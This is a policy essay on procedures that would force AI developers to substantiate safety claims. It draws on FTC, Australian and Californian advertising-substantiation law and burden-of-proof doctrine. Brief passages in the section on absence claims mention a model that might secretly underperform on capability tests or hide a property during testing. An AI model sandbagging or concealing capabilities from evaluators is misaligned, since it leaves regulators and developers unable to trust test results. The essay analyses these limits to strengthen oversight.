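# Challenge procedures that require AI developers to substantiate safety claims

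## What a challenge procedure is and what it asks of each side

A challenge procedure is a formal way to demand that a company back up one specific claim by a deadline or face a consequence. Some governments already use such procedures against advertisers, and drug and pesticide laws put the burden of proof on manufacturers in related ways. The developers of the most capable AI models now publish long documents, usually called system cards, that contain many safety claims. These are factual statements about what the models can do in dangerous fields, how they scored in tests, how well their safeguards hold and what precautions the company takes. It is not yet clear whether a regulator or an outsider could usefully challenge these claims one at a time.

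Suppose a developer releases a model and states that its safeguards block 99% of hazardous biology requests and that the model gives a novice no meaningful help towards a weapon. Real developers use similar wording. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines High biological capability as the ability to give novices "meaningful assistance" in creating known severe threats. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged that the model gives limited "uplift" (extra ability) to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

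### What an outsider can check

An outsider with an ordinary account can test part of the invented claim by sending 200 hazardous requests of her own and counting the refusals. If the model answers a third of them, that casts doubt on the 99% figure. If it answers two, the true refusal rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 96.4% to 99.7%. Her requests also differ from the developer's, and the percentage depends on what the developer counted as hazardous, how hard the senders tried to disguise it, and whether the test covered the bare model or the whole product with its filters. She also can't learn much about a persistent user from a rate per request. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made a hundred attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

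Even a tester's own count may be misleading. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk. A tester who sends hundreds of weapons questions could easily be flagged, and may then be measuring a stricter model than other people get.

An outside challenger mostly cannot test the half of the claim about novices, because when the model refuses to answer, she cannot tell what it knows. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on knowledge needed to create biological threats. The model scored 63.33%, well under OpenAI's 80% warning line. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raises the score to 90%, and OpenAI adopted this more cautious reading. An outsider could not have repeated the test, since OpenAI and its partner Gryphon Scientific have never published the questions. She may also be testing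 the wrong version of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the general-use version, has extra protections in biology and cybersecurity.

The developer holds most of the evidence and has good reason to keep some of it private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluators get the same access as any user, and that system cards often leave out the methods. Companies also withhold the details of their biological threat models, which might help people who want to cause harm. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines court disputes over automated systems and lists seven things that one side tends to have and the other to lack: access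 to models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. A challenger with money could hire some experts and buy some computing power, but only the developer can provide its test records.

### The parts of the procedure

The designer of a challenge procedure must settle seven things: the claim at issue, who may challenge it, what a challenger must show to start the process, the deadline, the standard of evidence, who decides, and what happens if the company fails.

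The claim has to be specific enough to be shown false. "Our model is safe" is too vague, but "Our model blocks 99% of hazardous biology requests" can be tested once someone has specified the set of requests, the date and the model version. The version matters especially for AI systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound finding about one can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing the model and the software around it. A developer may also retire the disputed model altogether. A demand for evidence therefore needs to require the developer to preserve that version and the records of its tests.

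The right to challenge could belong to one regulator, any public prosecutor, rival companies or everybody. Extending it to more parties brings in people who know where to look for problems, but also competitors who want to see the developer's file.

A badly chosen threshold for starting a challenge can defeat the procedure. Cen and colleagues describe a Catch-22 in which a party cannot justify its request for evidence without the evidence it is requesting. Their clearest example is TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA samples for criminal trials. They found 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over access to its source code, and the court declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. In *State v. Pickett*, where a New Jersey court did grant access, the defence could point to a hidden flaw in FST, another program based on the same method. That flaw was discovered only because a court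 in an earlier case had ordered the release of FST's code. For the invented claim, a sensible threshold would be evidence an outsider can get from an ordinary account, say a dozen hazardous requests that the model answered. Requiring proof that the true rate is below 99% would mean the challenger needs the evidence the procedure is meant to produce before it can begin. Having no threshold is also hard to defend, since each demand takes up the developer's staff time.

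The deadline and the standard of evidence depend on each other. If the developer must have held adequate evidence when it made the claim, ten days is plenty, because it only has to send a file it already has. The US Federal Trade Commission requires this of advertisers, who need a "reasonable basis" before they make an objective claim. If the developer may gather new evidence after the challenge, it will need months, and the public will rely on the claim in the meantime. The standard must also set the form and quality of the answer, such as whether the company's own tests are enough or someone independent must repeat them. One possible form is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that developers write safety cases so that reviewers can trace each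 conclusion back to its evidence.

The decision-maker could be an agency official, a judge or a technical panel. An open courtroom is a poor venue because the decision-maker has to read a file that contains hazardous biology. The consequences range from a correction, through a public notice or a fine, to an order suspending the model's release. A correction leaves the model on the market unchanged, but a suspension would expand the dispute from one sentence to the whole product, and the developer would fight it harder.

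### Two burdens and a presumption

Lawyers long used "burden of proof" for two different duties. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence to avoid losing a point by default. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the side that bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) depended on this difference. Under the US Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule, a claimant for disability benefits won whenever the evidence was even, and a coal miner had won his benefits that way. The Court struck the rule down because the Administrative Procedure Act puts the burden of persuasion on whoever seeks an order, unless a statute provides otherwise.

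The burden of persuasion can decide the outcome when the evidence is thin. In a variation on the example, the invented developer has only one small in-house study. A dozen novices planned laboratory work, half of them with the model and half without, and the two groups did about equally well. The challenger has a memo from a virologist who found that the model corrected two serious errors in a protocol. The study is too small to rule out a real effect, and the memo shows that the model can correct a protocol, but not that it would help a novice. A fair-minded official could easily judge the evidence evenly balanced. If the developer bears the burden of persuasion, its claim of "no meaningful help" fails and it must withdraw the claim, whereas the same evidence would leave the claim standing if the challenger bore the burden.

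The burden of proof changed the outcome in *Schaffer v. Weast*, a dispute about a disabled boy's schooling. An administrative law judge thought the evidence was close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the school district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the judge reconsidered, found the evidence in "equipoise" and ruled for the parents. Justice O'Connor (2005), writing for the Supreme Court, put the burden back on the side seeking relief, and remarked that very few cases will be so evenly balanced. That may be right about school plans, but it is less safe to assume for claims about what an AI model cannot do, where both sides may have little evidence.

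The parents' best argument in *Schaffer* was that nobody should have to prove facts that only the opponent knows. O'Connor answered that this principle has many exceptions, and that the parents had other protections: a right to see the school's records, a right to an independent evaluation at public expense, and lawyers' fees if they won. A person who doubts an AI developer's system card has no such protections. On O'Connor's reasoning, a legislature could help challengers either by moving the burden of persuasion to the developer or by leaving it where it is and giving challengers access to the evidence.

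A third device is a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that the decision-maker must accept once someone has shown certain facts, unless the other side disproves it. Ondecko's case also involved one. If a miner had black lung disease and had worked in the mines for at least ten years, the judge presumed that the work had caused the disease. For AI, a statute might require the decision-maker to presume that a model gives novices meaningful help if a challenger shows that the developer failed to keep its test records.

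How much this is worth depends on the type of presumption. Under the US federal rule of evidence, *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, the side facing a presumption only has to produce evidence against it, and the burden of persuasion does not shift. Idaho has the same rule. Under the Idaho Supreme Court's *Idaho Rules of Evidence Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, the evidence is enough if reasonable minds could conclude from it that the presumed fact does not exist. Otherwise, the fact counts as proved. North Dakota's version is stronger because the party facing a presumption must prove the presumed fact untrue, as the North Dakota Courts explain in their commentary. The dozen-novice study would probably satisfy Idaho's test, but it would not satisfy North Dakota's with the evidence evenly balanced.

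| Rule | Developer files nothing | Developer files its small study and the evidence is even |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger bears both burdens | Claim fails only if the virologist's memo persuades on its own | Claim stands |
| Developer must produce, challenger must persuade | Claim fails by default | Claim stands |
| Developer bears both burdens | Claim fails | Claim fails |
| Federal or Idaho presumption against the claim | Claim fails | Claim stands |
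| North Dakota presumption against the claim | Claim fails | Claim fails |

"Stands" here means that the challenge has failed, which doesn't show that the claim is true. Still, a burden of production alone would change a lot, because the company would have to hand over its evidence. A regulator who can see that the whole case rests on a study of twelve people knows what to ask next.

### Approval, disclosure, audit and liability

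Other kinds of oversight also force companies to produce evidence, but they differ from a targeted challenge in what triggers them and how much they cover. Approval before sale, for example, bars a company from selling a product until an official is satisfied with it. The United States made this mandatory for drugs only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, which killed more than 100 people. Approval covers the whole product, regardless of what the company has claimed. A challenge leaves the model on sale and covers only what the developer has claimed, so no one can challenge a developer about novices and weapons if it has said nothing on the subject.

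In routine disclosure, a company publishes what the law lists on a schedule, whether or not anyone has doubts, and often no one has to check it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) criticize California's SB 53 for this lack of checking in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They say the law kept the claims about catastrophic risk from an earlier bill but replaced that bill's outside verification with disclosure and incident reporting.

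Brundage and colleagues define the audits they want as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, combined with evaluation of its systems and practices against standards, all with deep access to private information. Verifying one claim is therefore part of an audit, but an auditor examines the company as a whole. Outside assessors also currently need the company's permission, and they work under contracts whose terms are usually confidential. A challenge starts when someone doubts a particular claim, and the company cannot decline it.

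Liability applies after harm has occurred, when an injured person sues and has to prove the case. Cen and colleagues found that many legal claims over AI stall or settle before trial because the claimant cannot make the early showing needed to obtain the company's files. Waiting for an injury is also a bad way to test a safety claim about biological weapons.

### Four kinds of safety claim

The evidence a developer could produce in answer to a challenge depends on what it has claimed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts safety claims by whether they are unconditional, hold only under stated constraints, or rest on the model's capabilities. For a challenge, it is more useful to sort claims by the evidence that would settle them.

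**Measured performance.** OpenAI reports that Astra scored 55.78% on 322 virology troubleshooting questions, compared with 31% for a strong human expert. Anyone with the questions, the settings and the same model version could rerun the test, so disputes about such a claim will mostly be about how to interpret the score.

**Absence of a capability.** A claim that a model gives novices no meaningful help is an absence claim, as is a claim that it lacks some tendency or hidden aim. A single test that reveals the property can refute such a claim, but no number of tests that fail to reveal it quite proves the claim. OpenAI describes its own capability results as a lower bound, since better prompting or further training might draw out more. Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient to show that a capability is present, and often adequate to establish narrow limits on what a model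 can do. They do not consider these tests sufficient for high-stakes absence claims, because a model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model secretly tried to underperform.

**Strength of safeguards.** The 99% figure is a claim of this kind. Such claims matter most when the developer cannot claim that the model lacks the dangerous capability. For example, Anthropic states in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. A blocking rate means little unless the developer also describes the attacker. For some tests, OpenAI reports how often the model resists an attacker who adapts to its answers, and how that rate changes as the number of attempts grows. It counts a single unsafe answer as a failure. A challenger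 who received only a rate for single requests could fairly ask for results like these.

**Company practice.** OpenAI also states that it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new safeguards until the work complied. The evidence for this is in logs, access records and the memories of staff, and nobody can test it by questioning the model. An ordinary investigator could follow most of this evidence, which is similar to what a bank or a chemical plant would have. Yet Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments of AI companies concentrate on the models and give comparatively little attention to how the companies manage risk.

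## Official demands for proof of advertising claims in the United States and Australia

In 1971 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices false advertising, began ordering companies to hand over the evidence behind their advertisements. Australia's consumer regulator has had a similar power since 2010. In both countries an official picks out a claim, and the company that made it has to answer. The systems differ mainly in what a company risks by giving a poor answer.

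### The 1971 resolution and the industry rounds

Section 5 of the FTC's founding statute bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". To prove that an advertisement was deceptive, the agency's staff traditionally had to show that it was false, so they had to test the product themselves. According to Shafer (1986), in *Developing Rational Standards for an Advertising Substantiation Policy*, this changed with a 1971 Commission resolution that required advertisers to submit, on request, whatever support they had for claims about safety, performance, efficacy or comparative price. Only material they already held when they made the claim counted.

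The Commission gave five reasons, nearly all of which depended on people outside the agency reading what companies sent in. Published evidence would help consumers choose between supposedly objective claims. Advertisers were not providing that evidence voluntarily. Competitors who could read the files would challenge claims that had no basis in fact. Advertisers who expected publication would make sure they had adequate evidence before making a claim. Finally, the Commission had few resources for finding unsupported claims, and consumers, businesses and public interest groups could read the files and alert it to possible violations.

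In 1971 the Commission sent its first demands to seven car manufacturers, followed by demands to twelve makers of television sets and eight makers of toothpaste and similar products. It ran 29 of these "industry rounds", the last in 1977.

In a round, the staff summarised a company's advertisements and listed the claims in them. From 1974 they paid more attention to implied claims. For each claim on the list, even if the company disputed that the advertisement made it, the company had to state whether it had held support when the advertisement first ran and each time it ran again. It also had to send every document that might "support, refute or otherwise relate to" the claim, so it could not send only its good test results. In 1976 the staff tried grouping companies by type of claim instead of by industry, and questioned four firms that advertised the results of preference polls and seven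 that promised energy savings. An AI regulator could also group developers by claim, for example by requesting evidence from every developer that says its model gives novices no meaningful help towards a weapon.

### Pfizer and the reasonable-basis rule

The resolution let the Commission ask for evidence but left open what would happen to a company that had none. The Commission answered that question in 1972, in a case about Pfizer's sunburn treatment, Un-Burn. Television advertisements said the product "anesthetizes nerves" and relieves pain fast, and the Commission's staff complained that Pfizer had no well-controlled scientific studies to support this. According to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 note in the *Duke Law Journal*, Pfizer had tested the product's safety on animals and people, but before the campaign it had not tested whether the product relieved pain in people.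 Its evidence consisted of experiments in which researchers injected the active ingredient into guinea pigs, and medical literature showing that doctors had used the ingredients on sunburn for at least fifty years.

The Commission held that a company acts unfairly if it makes a positive claim about a product without a reasonable basis, whether or not the claim is true. It reasoned that the buyer of an untested product bears the risk that it will not work, and that the maker should bear that risk instead by testing the product first. Unsupported claims also take customers away from rivals who compete honestly on price or quality. How much evidence a company needs would depend on the case. For some hazardous products only scientific or medical tests would be enough, while for others a review of the literature or the judgment of an experienced expert might be. The Commission did not find against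 Pfizer, because the staff had not proved that the company lacked a reasonable basis.

The Commission also limited its role in scientific disputes. It would consider whether tests existed, their general quality, and whether it was reasonable to rely on them, but it would not try to settle conclusively whether they were adequate. For an agency with a small technical staff, this is easier than repeating the tests.

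Shafer gives two reasons for punishing a company that makes a claim without evidence, even if the claim turns out to be true. First, an advertisement implies that the company has some grounds for what it says, and if it has none, that implication is false. Second, a company that doesn't check its claims is likely to make some false ones. The argument is strongest where customers can't check the claims themselves. Shafer cites the economists Darby and Karni on "credence" goods, whose value a normal buyer cannot judge even after using them, such as a car repair that may not have been necessary. Users can't check many AI safety claims either. For example, using a chatbot every day for a year doesn't show whether it would help a stranger make a pathogen.

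Under the Commission's rules, its own lawyers carry the burden of proof. In Shafer's analysis, the advertiser has only a burden of production, and if it produces nothing, the Commission presumes that the claim is untrue. The reasonable-basis rule also helps the Commission by changing what it has to prove. In the case of the invented developer, the Commission would only have to prove that a study of twelve novices is too small to support such a broad statement, which it could do from the developer's own file. It would not have to prove that the model does help novices.

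Two objections in the 1973 note also apply to AI. The Commission had just charged the makers of several headache remedies over claims of superior pain relief, on the theory that an unqualified claim is unfair when the scientific evidence conflicts. The first objection is that, under this theory, a single credible expert who disagreed could defeat almost any claim. Experts disagree about what AI test results mean, so a regulator who applied the theory could find nearly every claim about dangerous capabilities inadequate. The second objection is that advertisers might give up factual claims and sell by mood instead. A developer could similarly cut its system card down to generalities, and the public would lose information it has few other ways to get.

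By 1983 the Commission had issued 24 orders after litigation and 132 by consent under the new rule. But the sanction was mild, since a first violation normally brought only an order to stop, and the company paid a penalty only if it disobeyed. Reaching a penalty could also take a very long time. The 1973 note describes an older dispute over Geritol, whose makers kept advertising it as a cure for fatigue in defiance of a final order. The Commission obtained more than $800,000 in fines, but only after fifteen years of investigations, orders and evasions.

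### Why publication failed

The first four industries to answer, the makers of cars, air conditioners, television sets and electric shavers, sent the Commission volumes of data. The staff reported that two-thirds of the information was either questionable or too technical to understand. Makers of cold remedies delayed the release of their reports for almost a year, ostensibly to protect trade secrets, and by then the advertising campaign was old. Shafer adds that some companies sent material in foreign languages, and that the public generally could not see a file until at least a year after the advertisement first appeared. People rarely came to look at the files, and those who did were most often competitors. Shafer found no sign that the files had ever led to a lawsuit by a competitor or a consumer.

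One set of files did get read carefully, in 1972, when a public interest institute at Georgetown's law school studied the evidence behind 59 claims by television manufacturers. It judged 32 of them inadequately supported, and another 14 described features that every model had. Only four claims seem to have passed, and Sony, which had made some of those four, ran an advertisement based on the study under the headline "SONY. NO BALONEY." *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* treats this as an excellent example of how a competitor can use such material. It is only one example, but it suggests that the files were useful to a reader with enough expertise and time. Shafer thought groups such as Consumers Union were the natural readers, and wanted companies to supply summaries to make the experts' work easier. AI developers' files might find more expert readers, because researchers already study system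 cards. A year's delay would do more damage with AI, though, since the model might no longer be on sale.

In 1980, Congress barred the Commission from releasing material gathered in any process meant partly to find out whether someone had broken the law. Every industry round had that purpose, so publication ended. Shafer thinks neither Congress nor the Commission foresaw this effect when they were considering the amendment.

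The FTC (1984) then formally ended the rounds in a policy statement. It had concluded that they were costly for both the companies and the agency, and had "produced little or no law enforcement benefit" compared with investigating firms one at a time. From then on it would send non-public requests to individual companies, first by informal letter and then, if necessary, by civil investigative demand, a compulsory order similar to a subpoena. It expected to keep most of these investigations private until they were over because, it reasoned, the public can add little about what evidence a company holds.

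Shafer was not persuaded, because he found no estimate of the cost of answering a round in the comments that companies had sent to the Commission before it decided. Procter & Gamble came closest. It had been through four rounds covering 23 brands and more than 50 claims, and said that its submissions, over 1,000 pages in all, took hundreds of hours and cost "many thousands of dollars". Shafer concluded that the expense was probably minimal. That goes a little far, as companies may not have kept count, and the agency's staff also had to write the questions and read the answers. But the Commission's policy statement has no figures either.

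His other arguments are stronger. A House committee had urged the Commission in 1977 to revive the rounds because they deterred unsupported claims. A round can also reveal that no company in an industry has proof for a claim they all make, which an investigator who writes to only one company would miss. And the Commission could use a round to order a company to write a summary for lay readers, which it could not do by informal letter. The case for rounds seems even stronger for frontier AI. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models and they make similar claims about them, so a regulator could question all of them with about as much work as the Commission put into questioning the twelve television makers.

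### The 1984 rules on how much evidence is enough

The policy statement also set out how much evidence a company must hold, and the FTC has since applied the reasonable-basis rule to companies that sell AI products. The amount required depends first on the evidence the company claims to have. If it advertises that "tests prove" or "studies show" something, the FTC expects it to have at least that level of proof, and the same applies if it only implies a certain kind of evidence. A developer that wrote "expert testing shows that our safeguards block 99% of hazardous biology requests" would therefore need expert tests that produced that figure, and an engineer's well-informed estimate would not be enough, even if it were correct.

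If the advertisement neither states nor implies a level of proof, and there is no other evidence of what consumers expect, the Commission decides what is reasonable by weighing six factors:

- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

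These factors conflict when applied to the claim that a model gives novices no meaningful help towards a weapon. The consequences of error could be enormous, which is a reason to require a great deal of evidence, but a large study with human participants is slow and expensive, which is a reason to require less. The last factor would be the hardest to apply, because the field has no settled view of how much testing is enough.

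Shafer objected to giving weight to the benefits of a true claim when deciding how much proof to require. The maker of Lysol, a disinfectant, wanted to say that using it on household surfaces reduced the risk of illness. The Commission's chairman, James Miller, argued that consumers would be healthier if the claim was true and would lose only the price of the Lysol if it was false. Shafer replied that people who believed the claim might take less care to avoid infection in other ways, and that if a large promised benefit lowers the standard of proof, companies have a reason to promise more. His reply also applies to AI, since a customer who believes that a model's safeguards are nearly perfect may not add her own. He also rejected using an industry's usual practice to measure what is reasonable, because an industry where nobody tests properly is the one that most needs a regulator's attention.

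Companies under investigation often want to run new tests, but under the 1984 rules, evidence gathered after a claim cannot replace evidence the company should have held before making it. The Commission may consider the new evidence for three limited purposes. It can use the evidence to decide whether a case is worth bringing, and it often won't bring one if the claim has turned out to be true. It can also use the evidence to judge whether an apparent weakness in the earlier support mattered, and to narrow an order against a company that broke the rule. If the invented developer repeated its study with 300 novices after receiving a demand and found the same result, the Commission might drop the matter, but the developer would still have broken the law if the original study of twelve was not a reasonable basis for the claim. If the developer had changed the model in the meantime, the new study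 would provide little evidence about the old claim.

None of this applies if the Commission charges that a claim is false. Both the Commission and the company can then use evidence from any date. Approval from an industry's self-regulation group does not automatically protect a company either, because the Commission judges each case for itself. An AI developer presumably could not end an inquiry by pointing to a favourable review from an evaluator it had hired.

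### Australia's substantiation notice

Australian law lets a regulator demand evidence for advertising claims by a fixed deadline. Under the *Competition and Consumer Act 2010*, as in force on 1 July 2025 (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 2025), the regulator may send a "substantiation notice" to anyone who has made a claim in trade or commerce that promotes goods, services, land or a job. For most products, the regulator is the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC). It does not need a complaint or any suspicion that the claim is false. The notice must identify the claim, and one notice can cover several. Media companies that merely publish someone else's advertisement are exempt.

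The claim must promote something or appear intended to. A sentence about safeguards on a product page clearly qualifies. A developer might argue that its system card is a technical report and promotes nothing, but a regulator could answer that customers read it before they buy.

The company has 21 days to reply and can apply for more time within that period. The deadline does not pass while the regulator considers the request. Individuals, but not companies, may withhold material that might incriminate them or expose them to a penalty.

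The Act requires very little in a reply. The regulator can demand information or documents that "could be capable of substantiating or supporting" the claim. A study of a dozen novices could be capable of supporting the claim of no meaningful help, even if no careful scientist would rely on it. Under the notice provisions, weak evidence is not in itself a breach, and the company need not have held the evidence when it made the claim. The provisions do not specify whether a company complies by replying honestly that it has nothing to provide.

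This form of request is also narrower than the one the FTC used in its rounds, because it does not cover documents that refute the claim. A developer with one favourable test and three unfavourable ones could try sending only the favourable one, though a court might find the reply misleading. A careful regulator would use another part of the same provision, which lets it specify the kinds of documents it wants if they are relevant to substantiating the claim. It could ask for the results of every biology test on the model version named in the notice.

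The penalties for failing to cooperate are small. A company that does not reply in time faces a maximum of A$16,500, and one that sends false or misleading information faces up to A$27,500. For individuals, the limits are A$3,300 and A$5,500. A company that makes a false or misleading claim about its products, however, can face a penalty of A$50 million, or three times the benefit it gained if that is higher. A large company that cannot support its claim could therefore save money by ignoring the notice. Publicity gives the regulator a more effective way to respond. If the regulator considers a public warning to be in the public interest, it may issue one stating that the company failed to respond and naming the matter the notice was about, even if it suspects no other breach of the law.

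Parliament set higher penalties for financial services. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates that sector, can send an almost identical notice with the same 21-day limit. ASIC's *Australian Consumer Law substantiation notices* lists the maximum penalty for a company as the greater of three times the benefit it obtained and 10% of its annual turnover, with a cap on the turnover figure. The ACCC also has a stronger general power to demand information under section 155 of the Act. According to the text on the website Australian Competition Law, a person who defies such a demand can go to prison for two years, and cannot refuse to answer on the ground of self-incrimination.

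No public count of the ACCC's substantiation notices seems to be readily available, although its annual report must give the number of section 155 notices, according to Australian Competition Law's *Competition and Consumer Act 2010 (Cth)*. In a September 2022 speech, the regulator's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, asked businesses whether they could back up their environmental claims if they received a substantiation notice. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Are you ready to substantiate your green claims*, the speech was a sign that notices might become the preferred way to investigate such claims.

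There is no well-known example of a notice about an AI claim, but the Act does not require the regulator to announce notices, so some may have been sent without the public knowing. The power almost certainly covers AI products. The Australian Treasury (2024) concluded that the consumer law could address harms from AI across much of the economy. Another law firm's guide, Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *AI-washing and cyber-washing*, warns that companies which exaggerate what their AI can do risk breaching it. MinterEllison's *Contentious AI* notes that US regulators have already acted against companies over exaggerated AI claims, and predicts similar actions in Australia. These warnings are mostly about companies that overstate how much AI their products use or how well it works. Claims about dangerous capabilities would be new to the regulator.

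### The two systems compared

| | FTC demand since 1984 | Australian substantiation notice |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Staff decide to investigate a firm's claim | Any claim that promotes goods, services, land or a job |
| Deadline | Set by the Commission in each case | 21 days, unless the regulator extends it |
| Evidence that counts | What the company held before it made the claim, with limited use of later evidence | Anything that could be capable of supporting the claim, whatever its date |
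| Silence | No penalty for ignoring a letter, but a compulsory demand can follow | Up to A$16,500 for a company, and possibly a public warning |
| Weak evidence | A violation in itself, usually followed by an order to stop | No breach in itself |

The triggers differ less than they appear to, because neither regulator needs an outside complaint. Shafer remarks that requiring evidence from advertisers whom nobody had accused of misconduct was new in American law. The Australian regulator's main advantage is that the statute sets out both its power to request evidence and the deadline for responding, so a company has less room to dispute whether and when it must answer.

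The effect of a 21-day limit also depends on how long the evidence for an AI claim takes to gather. A developer could run thousands of automated requests through its model in an afternoon, so it could publish a blocking rate first and measure it only when a notice arrived. Only an explicit rule that the evidence must come first would stop it from publishing a guess. To support a claim that the model gives novices no meaningful help, the developer would have to recruit novices, train them and complete a laboratory study, which it could not do in three weeks. For that claim, the deadline works much like the American requirement of prior evidence.

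The consequences differ most when a company replies on time with poor evidence. In Australia, the developer with the study of a dozen novices could submit it by the deadline and owe no penalty. To win a penalty over the claim itself, the regulator would have to prove in court that the claim was false or misleading. In the United States, the Commission could build its case around the same study, though the developer would probably face only an order to stop making the claim.

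## Prosecutors, private plaintiffs and competitors as challengers

The FTC and the ACCC are national regulators that decide for themselves which claims to question. California gives a similar power to state and local officials but not to the public, and its courts have upheld that choice. Rival companies can sue under federal law or file a challenge with a forum set up by the advertising industry, where the advertiser has to support its claim.

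### California's demand for the facts

In 1972, the year of the Pfizer decision, California's legislature gave officials the power to demand evidence for advertising claims. *Section 17508* (2023) of the California Business and Professions Code lets the attorney general, the director of consumer affairs and any district attorney, city attorney or county counsel demand in writing that a company advertising to consumers in the state provide "evidence of the facts" behind a claim. The law originally covered claims that purported to rest on evidence or that compared a product with other brands, and it now covers any claim that purports to rest on a fact.

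The official can write to the company without a complaint or grounds for suspicion, but must do so within a year of the last day the claim appeared. Local officials must notify the attorney general first. If the company does not adequately substantiate the claim "within a reasonable time", or if there is reason to believe the claim is false or misleading, the official can ask a court to make the company withdraw or change it. The official can also tell the public what is wrong with the claim, taking care to protect trade secrets.

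The word "adequately" makes this stronger than the Australian notice, which a company can satisfy with anything that could be capable of supporting its claim. A district attorney could tell the invented AI developer that a study of twelve novices is not enough to show that its model gives novices no meaningful help towards a weapon. But in court, section 17508 puts the burden of proof on the plaintiff, so the district attorney would have to prove the claim false or misleading. The district attorney can issue a public warning without first winning in court, so that may be the more useful power for a claim like this.

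### Why the court in King Bio kept the public out

The National Council Against Health Fraud, a private group, sued King Bio, a seller of homeopathic remedies, over its advertising for 50 products. King Bio had labeled them as relief for colds, stress, snoring, tobacco cravings and other problems. The group had not tested any of the products. It called an expert who testified that homeopathic remedies in general do not work, and argued that King Bio should have to prove that its products did. The group lost at trial and appealed. The California Court of Appeal's decision, *National Council Against Health Fraud, Inc. v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (2003), became the state's leading decision on who may demand substantiation.

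The group conceded that existing law put the burden of proof on the plaintiff, and asked the court to change the law to help fight health fraud. The court considered the burden of production and the burden of persuasion separately and refused to shift either, mainly because the legislature had given prosecutors the power to demand evidence and withheld it from everyone else. A private plaintiff who could force a company to produce its evidence just by filing a complaint would in effect have the same power.

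The court also thought the legislature's choice was sensible. A short list of officials protects advertisers from "undue harassment", and those officials must take care with trade secrets, a duty private plaintiffs would not have. The group's own conduct illustrated the risk of harassment. It had sent King Bio 1,053 written questions and requests for admissions, including eleven requests about a single cold remedy, when California's normal limit was 35 of each type. The trial judge excused King Bio from answering them and fined the group $900. A system card contains many claims, so an unlimited public right to challenge them could produce a similar volume of requests. Limiting each challenge to one claim would prevent much of this.

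The court said that judges shift the burden of persuasion only when there is a substantial probability that the defendant did wrong and the wrongdoing has made proof practically impossible. Even then, the plaintiff must first produce some evidence. If evidence was lost or destroyed, for example, the plaintiff must show that the defendant failed to keep it and that this failure probably caused harm. An AI developer that deleted its test logs might meet this standard, but one that keeps its biology questions secret for safety reasons would not, even though an outsider would find its claim just as hard to disprove.

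The court's last reason does not apply well to AI. The court said that false advertising is not inherently hard to prove, because anyone can buy a homeopathic remedy and test it. An outsider can buy access to an AI model too, but she can't find out what information about weapons it contains if it refuses to answer.

### Kwan and the buyer who doubts a study

Serena Kwan bought SeroVital, a supplement whose maker said that clinical tests showed it raised human growth hormone by an average of 682%. She sued, alleging that the only study the maker cited on its website was not credible and had never been peer reviewed. The trial judge told her that attacking the study's methods was not enough and that she needed facts that disproved the claim, such as a test of the same formula that found no such increase. Her next complaint contained no such facts, so the judge dismissed the case, and a federal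 appeals court affirmed the dismissal in 2017. In *Kwan v. SanMedica International*, Judge Erickson described the King Bio rule as firmly established in California. The law firm Cozen O'Connor notes that courts have also rejected private suits over a mere lack of substantiation under Illinois and New Jersey law.

The rule would affect the hypothetical developer's two claims differently. A subscriber who sent 200 hazardous requests and received answers to a third of them would have evidence that contradicts the claimed 99% blocking rate. If she doubted the claim about novices, she could only criticise the developer's study, as Kwan did, and a court would probably dismiss her case. Private buyers can therefore challenge claims they can test, but not those that depend on the developer's own evidence. People who bought nothing would find it even harder to sue. Since 2004, California's unfair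 competition law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. Nonprofits invoked this law when they sued AI companies in November 2026.

A private plaintiff can also lose because experts disagree. *Regulators, Not Private Plaintiffs, Should Judge Substantiation for Consumer-Product Health Claims* (Bond and Graham, 2017) describes a 2015 case about joint supplements in which a federal appeals court required the plaintiffs to allege that all reasonable experts considered the claims false. Under that test, one reasonable expert who agrees with the company is enough to protect its claim. The FTC's headache-remedy theory had raised the opposite worry, that a single dissenter could defeat a claim. Trial judges in California were then divided on the question. In 2016, one let a case about a joint-health drink continue because the plaintiff had offered "principled critiques" of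 the maker's studies. The next year, another ruled for the sellers of a ginkgo product because a qualified expert supported them.

Bond and Graham, lawyers at Kelley Drye, think regulators should be the only judges of whether evidence is adequate. Their example is the claim that folic acid reduces certain birth defects. The US Food and Drug Administration had two randomised trials and five observational studies, and its advisers disagreed about whether that was enough. The agency approved the claim after weighing the public health effects, whereas a private plaintiff could have attacked any weakness in the studies. This is a good reason to have an expert official judge the evidence, but a weaker reason to let only officials ask for it.

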